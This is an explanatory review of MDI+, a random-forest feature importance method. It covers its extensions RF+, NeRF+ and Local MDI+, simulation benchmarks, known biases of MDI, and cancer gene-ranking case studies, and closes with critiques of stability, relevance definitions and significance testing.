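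For classification, they tested RF+ with logistic regression on four datasets. The F1 score rose by 3.6% on average, improving on three datasets and staying about the same on the fourth. This score combines the share of true cases that a model detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes the same trade-off over all cutoffs, rose on all four datasets, by 2.3% on average. On breast cancer subtypes, RF+ classified 88.4% of test samples correctly with logistic regression and 87.3% with ridge, compared with 86.1% for the random forest.

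These results matter for MDI+ because, under Yu's predictability principle, a biologist can learn about cancer cells from an importance score only if the model behind it has captured something real about them. But good predictions can't establish which features are responsible. Two highly correlated genes may predict a drug's effect equally well when only one of them causes it.

Tang, Levina and Zhu extend RF+ to samples connected by a network, such as students linked by friendships. Their method, NeRF+, adds features that describe each sample's position in the network and a penalty that makes the predictions for connected samples more similar.

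### Choosing the settings

Sometimes users can choose the settings based on the problem, such as Huber regression for data with outliers. Often, though, several choices are defensible, and Agarwal and colleagues then apply the PCS principles to a list of candidates, each combining added variables, a GLM and a metric.

The analyst first drops every candidate whose RF+ model predicts worse than the random forest on a held-out test set. This standard is relative, so a candidate can pass while explaining very little if the forest itself predicts poorly. The forest's R-squared did not exceed 0.1 on six of the 24 drugs.

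The analyst then tests stability by resampling the forest's trees with replacement several times. Each remaining candidate is used to rank the features in every resampled forest. The analyst keeps the candidate whose rankings agree most, averaged over all pairs of its rankings. This takes little computation because a forest's score is an average of tree scores that have already been computed. imodels uses ten resamples by default.

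The measure of agreement is rank-based overlap (RBO), which gives the top of the list the most weight:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the share of features that the top $d$ places of the two lists have in common, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1. imodels sets $p$ to 0.9, which puts most of the weight on roughly the first ten features. If two long lists differ only in the order of their top two features, their RBO is 0.9. If they differ only in the order of the features in places 10 and 11, it is 0.996. This emphasis on the top of the list suits a biologist who will test only a few genes.

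An analyst who doesn't want to rely on a single candidate can combine several. The analyst ranks the features with every candidate that passes the prediction check, then orders them by their median rank. The argument for combining is that models with similar accuracy can describe the same data in different but equally valid ways.

Agarwal and colleagues tested both approaches with four candidates, pairing ridge or lasso regression with R-squared or mean absolute error. Lasso is a form of regularization that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Using real gene expression data, they simulated responses from known signal genes with two formulas, one with only linear effects and another with interactions. All four candidates passed the prediction check. Ridge with R-squared had the most stable rankings and usually the highest AUROC. The median ranking typically fell between the candidates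 in accuracy and outperformed MDI and MDI-oob.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the winning candidate is also the default for regression. An analyst who skipped the procedure would have made the same choice. A harder test would include data for which the default is a poor choice, such as data with many outliers, to check whether the procedure rejects the default.

The prediction check can't distinguish between candidates that differ only in their metric. Ridge with R-squared and ridge with absolute error use the same RF+ model and make identical predictions, so they pass or fail together. The choice between them then depends only on stability, but a metric can give stable rankings without measuring importance well. For example, a metric that rewarded partial predictions for varying widely, whether or not they matched the responses, might rank features very consistently.

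The stability test also has a weakness, because it resamples only the trees. All the trees come from the same cell lines, and each tree's regression uses the full dataset. With enough trees, each candidate's rankings would be nearly identical across the resampled forests, even if a new set of cell lines would produce a very different list. Agarwal and colleagues mention refitting the forest with different random seeds as another option, but that also reuses the same cell lines. Resampling the cell lines and refitting the forest each time would be more informative but would take much more computation.

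### Scores for single predictions

MDI+ gives each feature one score for the whole dataset. A doctor may instead want to know which features drove the prediction for one patient. Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Local MDI+*, a group that includes Yu, adapt the method to this purpose. Their score for feature $k$ and sample $x$ in one tree is

$$\mathrm{LMDI}^+_k(x) = \tilde\Psi^{(k)}(x)^\top\hat\beta^{(k)}_\lambda$$

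In each tree, feature $k$'s local MDI+ score for a sample is the part of the regression's prediction that comes from the feature's stumps and raw value. The score is zero in a tree that never splits on the feature. Local MDI+ averages the scores over the trees and ranks features by absolute value, since a feature can raise or lower a prediction. In the four-observation example with centred variables, the ridge model's prediction for the first observation is 1.71, which is the mean of 5 minus 2.5 for $X_1$ and minus 0.79 for $X_2$. The formula doesn't include the sample's actual response, so the scores are calculated the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong.

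Liang and colleagues compared Local MDI+ with TreeSHAP, LIME and Local MDI on 12 public datasets. LIME randomly alters a sample and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, while Local MDI adds up impurity decreases along a sample's path through each tree. For every training sample, they kept the 10% of features that a method ranked highest and replaced the others with their averages. They then trained a new forest on the altered data and tested it on unaltered samples. Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.25, where 1 is best, followed by LIME at 2.17, TreeSHAP at 2.83 and Local MDI at 3.75.

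The test may favour methods that choose similar features for every sample. If the chosen features vary widely, each column of the altered data consists mostly of averages, and the new forest has little to learn from. But explanations for single samples are useful because the important features can differ between samples. Simulations with known signal features avoid this problem, and Local MDI+ generally did best in those too.

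To measure stability, Liang and colleagues fitted five forests to each dataset with different random seeds and counted how many distinct features entered each sample's top 10%. Fewer distinct features mean more consistent explanations. Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.17 among the four methods. It also works with gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the previous ones. Its average rank in the retraining test with gradient boosting was 1.08, ahead of LIME at 2.33 and TreeSHAP at 2.58.

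Local MDI+ is usually slower than TreeSHAP and faster than LIME. On a dataset about superconductors with 81 features, reduced to 2,000 samples, the methods took the following number of seconds per sample on 16 processor cores:

| Forest | Local MDI+ | TreeSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trees, at least 5 samples per leaf | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.235 |
| 100 trees, fully grown | 0.150 | 0.091 | 0.257 |
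| 1,000 trees, at least 5 samples per leaf | 0.496 | 0.093 | 0.550 |

MDI+ fits the regressions once, which takes more computation when there are more splits. Scoring a new sample then requires only multiplying by the fitted coefficients, so the method suits a model that stays fixed better than one that needs frequent refitting.

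## Does MDI+ find the right features, and does it do so reliably?

With real data, nobody knows for certain which features matter, so Agarwal and colleagues began with simulations. They took the features from real datasets, which preserves their correlations, and calculated the responses from a few features chosen at random. An accurate importance score should rank these signal features above the rest. The researchers then applied MDI+ to two cancer datasets, where they could compare its rankings with published biological findings.

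### Simulations with known signal features

The features came from four datasets: the cancer cell lines, with 1,000 genes drawn at random for each run; two other genomic datasets, with 41 and 264 features; and a dataset called Juvenile, with 277. Each run used between 100 and 1,500 samples. The expected response followed one of four formulas:

| Formula | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Linear | $X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4+X_5$ |
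| Threshold interactions | $T_{12}+T_{34}+T_{56}$ |
| Polynomial interactions | $X_1+X_3+X_5+X_1X_2+X_3X_4+X_5X_6$ |
| Linear plus threshold | $X_1+X_3+X_5+T_{12}+T_{34}+T_{56}$ |

The threshold interaction $T_{jk}$ equals 1 when $X_j$ and $X_k$ are both positive and 0 otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues added noise to set the proportion of variance explained (PVE) at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8; estimates in genomics range from about 0.05 to 0.4. They ran each combination 50 times and averaged the AUROC separately for MDI+, MDI, MDI-oob, MDA and TreeSHAP.

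MDI+ with its regression defaults ranked the features most accurately, often beating the runner-up, usually MDI-oob or MDA, by more than 10%. The lead was largest when PVE was low, as it is in most biological data. MDI+ also led across different numbers of signal features and with anywhere from 10 to 2,000 genes.

Three of the four formulas contain linear terms, which suit the raw features that MDI+ adds to the regression. MDI+ also led on the threshold formula, which has no linear terms. But even there, the expected response tends to rise with each signal feature, so a straight line captures part of the effect. None of the formulas gives any feature a U-shaped effect, which a straight line could miss entirely.

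AUROC also weights all parts of the ranking equally. Moving a signal gene from 600th place to 500th raises AUROC about as much as moving it from 101st to first, but only the second change would matter to a biologist who can test ten genes.

For yes-or-no responses, Agarwal and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels at random. MDI+ beat the older scores by more than 10% in most scenarios with either ridge or logistic regression, though logistic regression was usually slightly better.

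To test the effect of outliers, Agarwal and colleagues picked a non-signal feature and corrupted the responses of the samples with its most extreme values, up to 5% of all samples. They set the responses to around 10 or 25 for samples with low values and around −10 or −25 for samples with high values, which made the feature appear to have a strong linear effect. MDI+ with Huber regression and a matching metric often remained accurate, while default MDI+ and the older scores deteriorated much more. They chose Huber regression knowing that the data had outliers, so an analyst who doesn't notice them may not get this benefit.

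They also hid two signal features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, from the forest and scored the rankings of the remaining features, and MDI+ still scored highest. In the three formulas with interactions, $X_1$ and $X_2$ interact only with each other, so hiding both removes one interaction entirely and leaves the others intact. Hiding only one feature of an interacting pair would be a harder test.

### Which parts of MDI+ help

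MDI+ differs from MDI in using raw features, LOO evaluation and a ridge penalty. To see what each contributes, Agarwal and colleagues used the cell-line and Enhancer datasets to compare default MDI+ with MDI, MDI-oob and three versions that used OLS: one with raw features, one with LOO and one with both.

When each leaf held at least five samples, adding raw features, leave-one-out (LOO) evaluation or both improved on MDI. With fully grown trees on the gene data, however, plain MDI beat MDI-oob and both OLS versions that used LOO. In that setting, evaluating on samples not used for fitting made the rankings worse until the ridge penalty was added.

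Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting, and a rough count supports this. A bootstrap sample of 472 cell lines contains about 298 distinct ones, so a fully grown tree has about 297 splits. OLS then estimates about 297 stump coefficients from 472 samples, not counting any raw features. With so many coefficients, the estimates are unstable and predict left-out samples poorly, even for features that matter. Ridge shrinks the coefficients, and the full combination matched or beat the other versions in nearly all settings.

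The comparison did not include ridge without the other two changes, so it can't show how much of the improvement ridge would achieve alone. It also used only the linear and polynomial formulas, both of which favour raw features.

### Tests of MDI's known biases

The correlation test used 250 samples and 100 features. Fifty features were correlated with one another, at levels from 0.5 to 0.99, and the other fifty were independent noise. Six of the correlated features determined the response through the linear-plus-threshold formula.

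At a PVE of 0.4, every method ranked the signal features above the independent noise on average, although the gap was small for MDI and TreeSHAP. At a PVE of 0.1 and high correlation, MDI and TreeSHAP ranked the independent noise above the signal, but MDI+, MDI-oob and MDA did not. As correlation rose, the forest made a larger share of its splits on the independent noise, and MDI is more inflated for features with more splits, according to Proposition 4. MDI+ showed the same bias when Agarwal and colleagues evaluated it on in-bag samples, so LOO is the main reason MDI+ avoids the bias.

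The second test concerned bias related to entropy, which is higher for features with many, evenly spread values. Of the five features, only one with two values affected the response. The others were a continuous feature and three with 4, 10 and 20 categories. With 50 to 1,000 samples, MDI was the only method that failed to identify the two-valued feature. MDI+ avoids both biases, but so do MDI-oob and MDA, which are older and simpler.

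In the correlation test, all the correlated pairs have the same correlation. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, show that uneven correlations can be more damaging. In their simulation, the response is $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \epsilon$, where the features and the noise each have variance 1. The two signal features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and all other pairs among the five features have a correlation of 0.8. Each of the three useless features is strongly correlated with both signals, so its correlation with the response is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for each signal feature. MDI scored the useless features highest on average over 1,000 runs.

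MDI+ keeps the forest's splits, so it inherits any bias toward the useless features. Fröhlich and colleagues warn that a correction applied after training may not recover the signal when the splits are badly biased. Their own method reweights the samples at each node so that a feature is uncorrelated with the others when the algorithm considers splitting on it. But MDI+ also refits the coefficients, which could help. If its regression recovered the true linear effects, each signal feature would have an R-squared of 0.5 and each useless feature zero.

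Accurate coefficients can also hurt. Suppose $Y = X_1 - X_2$, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The variance of $Y$ is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. With the correct coefficients, the partial prediction from $X_1$ leaves out all of $X_2$, so its errors have variance 1 and its R-squared is

$$1 - \frac{1}{0.4} = -1.5$$

$X_2$ has the same score. A useless feature with a coefficient of zero scores 0, so it ranks above both. Ridge shrinks the coefficients, but the score of $X_1$ stays negative unless its coefficient falls below 0.4.

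This calculation assumes a purely linear fit, and a real forest's stumps would complicate it. It still identifies a situation the published simulations barely cover, because all the terms in their formulas have positive coefficients and the correlation test uses only positive correlations. It would be useful to add simulations in which pairs of similar genes have opposing effects.

### Drug response and breast cancer

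For each of the 24 drugs in the drug study, Agarwal and colleagues ranked the 5,000 genes whose expression varied most across the cell lines, again using 32 random splits of the data.

The original study of these cell lines identified genes whose expression predicts the response to particular drugs. MDI+ ranked all but one of them in the top five for their drugs. The exception was *MDM2*, a known predictor of the response to Nutlin-3. MDI+ ranked it 17th, and the older scores ranked it lower still.

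The team also trained new forests on only the ten genes that each method ranked highest and compared their predictions on the test data.

| | MDI+ | TreeSHAP | MDI | MDI-oob | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of *MDM2* for Nutlin-3 | 17 | 30 | 35 | 22 | 53 |
| Drugs for which the top 10 genes predicted best | 12 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Drugs for which the top 10 genes predicted worst | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 |

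The well-known genes do little to distinguish the methods. All five methods ranked *ERBB2* first for lapatinib and *SLFN11* first for both irinotecan and topotecan, and all five had *EGFR* in the top five for erlotinib. The known predictors also come from the study that introduced the dataset, so recovering them partly replicates that study on the same cell lines. A method that finds strong, well-known effects may still be unreliable for the weaker, unknown ones that a biologist hopes to discover.

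Agarwal and colleagues point out a different weakness in the comparison of top-ten lists. Ten nearly independent genes usually carry more information than ten highly correlated ones, so a method can win by avoiding near-duplicates, even if the genes it leaves out matter just as much.

The clearest advantage of MDI+ was stability. For 22 of the 24 drugs, its top-ten lists from the 32 splits contained the fewest distinct genes. For all 24, it had the most genes that made the top ten in every split. For the drug 17-AAG, the gene *MMP24* came second overall under both MDI+ and MDA, but its average rank was 3.4 under MDI+ and 194.5 under MDA. MDI+ was also the most stable when only the forest's random seed changed.

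Even MDI+ was unstable for some drugs. For example, its fifth-ranked gene for AZD0530 had an average rank of 34. Any two training sets share about 80% of their cell lines, so rankings from entirely new cell lines would probably differ more.

The rankings may also be stable for a reason unrelated to accuracy. A gene's raw expression values, unlike its stumps, stay the same from forest to forest. Adding them could therefore make the rankings more stable even for genes whose true effects are far from linear.

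The breast cancer study used 5,000 genes from 1,083 patients to predict which of five subtypes each patient had. RF+ was more accurate than the random forest at this task. Agarwal and colleagues compared MDI+ with MDI, MDA and TreeSHAP, and MDI+ again had the fewest distinct genes in its top ten across the splits. Every method ranked *ESR1*, the gene for an estrogen receptor, first overall, but its average rank was 1.9 for MDI+, 4.5 for MDA, 7.6 for TreeSHAP and 13.9 for MDI. The top 15 genes from MDI+ predicted the subtypes about as well as the top 25 from the other methods.

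The subtypes come from PAM50, a test that assigns them from the expression of 50 genes, so a good ranking partly recovers the genes used in the test. Agarwal and colleagues highlight *RRM2* and *SFRP1*, which only MDI+ ranked in the top 25, and cite studies that connect them with breast cancer. Both are PAM50 genes. But MDA and TreeSHAP found other PAM50 genes that MDI+ left out, such as *CDC20* and *MKI67*. The study is good evidence that MDI+ can find genes that define a label, but weaker evidence that it can find genes that drive a disease.

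### Important in what sense?

The simulations count a feature as important if it enters the formula for the response. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) explains that this is one definition among several, depending on what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. An irrelevant feature might be unrelated to the response when considered alone, or it might add no information once the other features are known. Removing it might leave the best possible predictions unchanged, a model's output might not depend on it, or changing it in an experiment might not change the response.

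These definitions can conflict. If gene A controls gene B, and gene B alone determines the response to a drug, then gene A is a cause of the response but adds no information once gene B's expression is known. A biologist looking for a drug target and a doctor looking for a cheap diagnostic test would want different rankings.

Raskutti and colleagues conclude that MDI does not correspond to any single definition. Their counterexample has two identical features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a response equal to $X_1$. $X_2$ adds nothing given $X_1$, but the two are interchangeable to the tree-growing algorithm, so some trees split on $X_1$ and others on $X_2$, and both features receive positive scores.

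This objection carries over to MDI+. In each tree, the feature chosen for the split would get nearly all the credit, so each copy would end up with about half across the forest. Ridge and LOO don't help, because the two features are equally good predictors. Agarwal and colleagues define MDI+ by its procedure and do not specify a population quantity that it estimates. A high score means that a feature's part of the fitted regression predicts the response well, but it doesn't establish that the feature adds unique information or has a causal effect.

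Raskutti and colleagues also argue that researchers should benchmark methods against one another only when the methods address the same definition of relevance. This objection weakens the comparison with MDA and TreeSHAP, which measure how a particular model uses a feature. It weakens the comparison with MDI less, since scientists use both MDI and MDI+ to search for features that affect the response. Raskutti and colleagues add that a method can give stable results even if it measures the wrong kind of relevance, so the stability of MDI+ does not answer the objection.

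Another concern is whether a score relies on unrealistic data. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, test for this in MDA. They shuffle a feature and measure how far each altered sample lies from the training samples in the leaves where it lands. They then compare this distance with the distance after shuffling an artificial feature that is independent of everything else. A significantly larger distance for the real feature suggests that the forest is extrapolating. In a simulation with two features correlated at 0.75, the p-values for that pair were about 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5.

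MDI+ does not shuffle features, so TRIP does not apply to it directly. A milder version of the problem remains, because a partial prediction combines one feature's real values with the averages of all the others, which may not resemble any actual sample. The regression in MDI+ is linear in its constructed variables, so it should extrapolate more smoothly than a forest. Hooker and Mentch found that shuffling did not disrupt the rankings from a linear regression, which is reassuring.

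TRIP would be hard to adapt to gene rankings. Foote and Krizanc found that it loses its ability to detect extrapolation as the number of features grows towards 250, because the distances between samples become too similar. For a prostate cancer dataset, they kept 630 genes and combined them into seven components before applying the test. The resulting scores describe groups of genes, so they are less useful for choosing a single gene to study.

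### Significance and independent evidence

MDI+ ranks features but doesn't test their significance, so a biologist can't tell from the ranking which genes have real effects and which are noise. Even if no gene affected the response, MDI+ would still rank one first. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing inference methods for generalized linear models (GLMs) could lead to a test. Such a test would have to account for the fact that the forest already used the same responses to choose its splits.

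Methods with error control exist for the older scores, MDI and MDA. *Nonparametric IPSS* (2025) describes a way to select features while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. In experiments with random forests and gradient boosting, the method kept this rate at the chosen level with both scores and found more relevant features with MDI. MDI can therefore be useful in a procedure that controls errors, despite its biases. Future work could test whether MDI+ does better in the same role.

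All the performance results for MDI+ described here come from its developers. Members of the original team also worked on the main extensions, NeRF+ by Tang and colleagues and Local MDI+ by Liang and colleagues. The developers have published their code and processed data, so other researchers can check the results. Agarwal and colleagues call their simulations and case studies a first step and ask for a formal protocol and shared benchmarks for evaluating importance scores.
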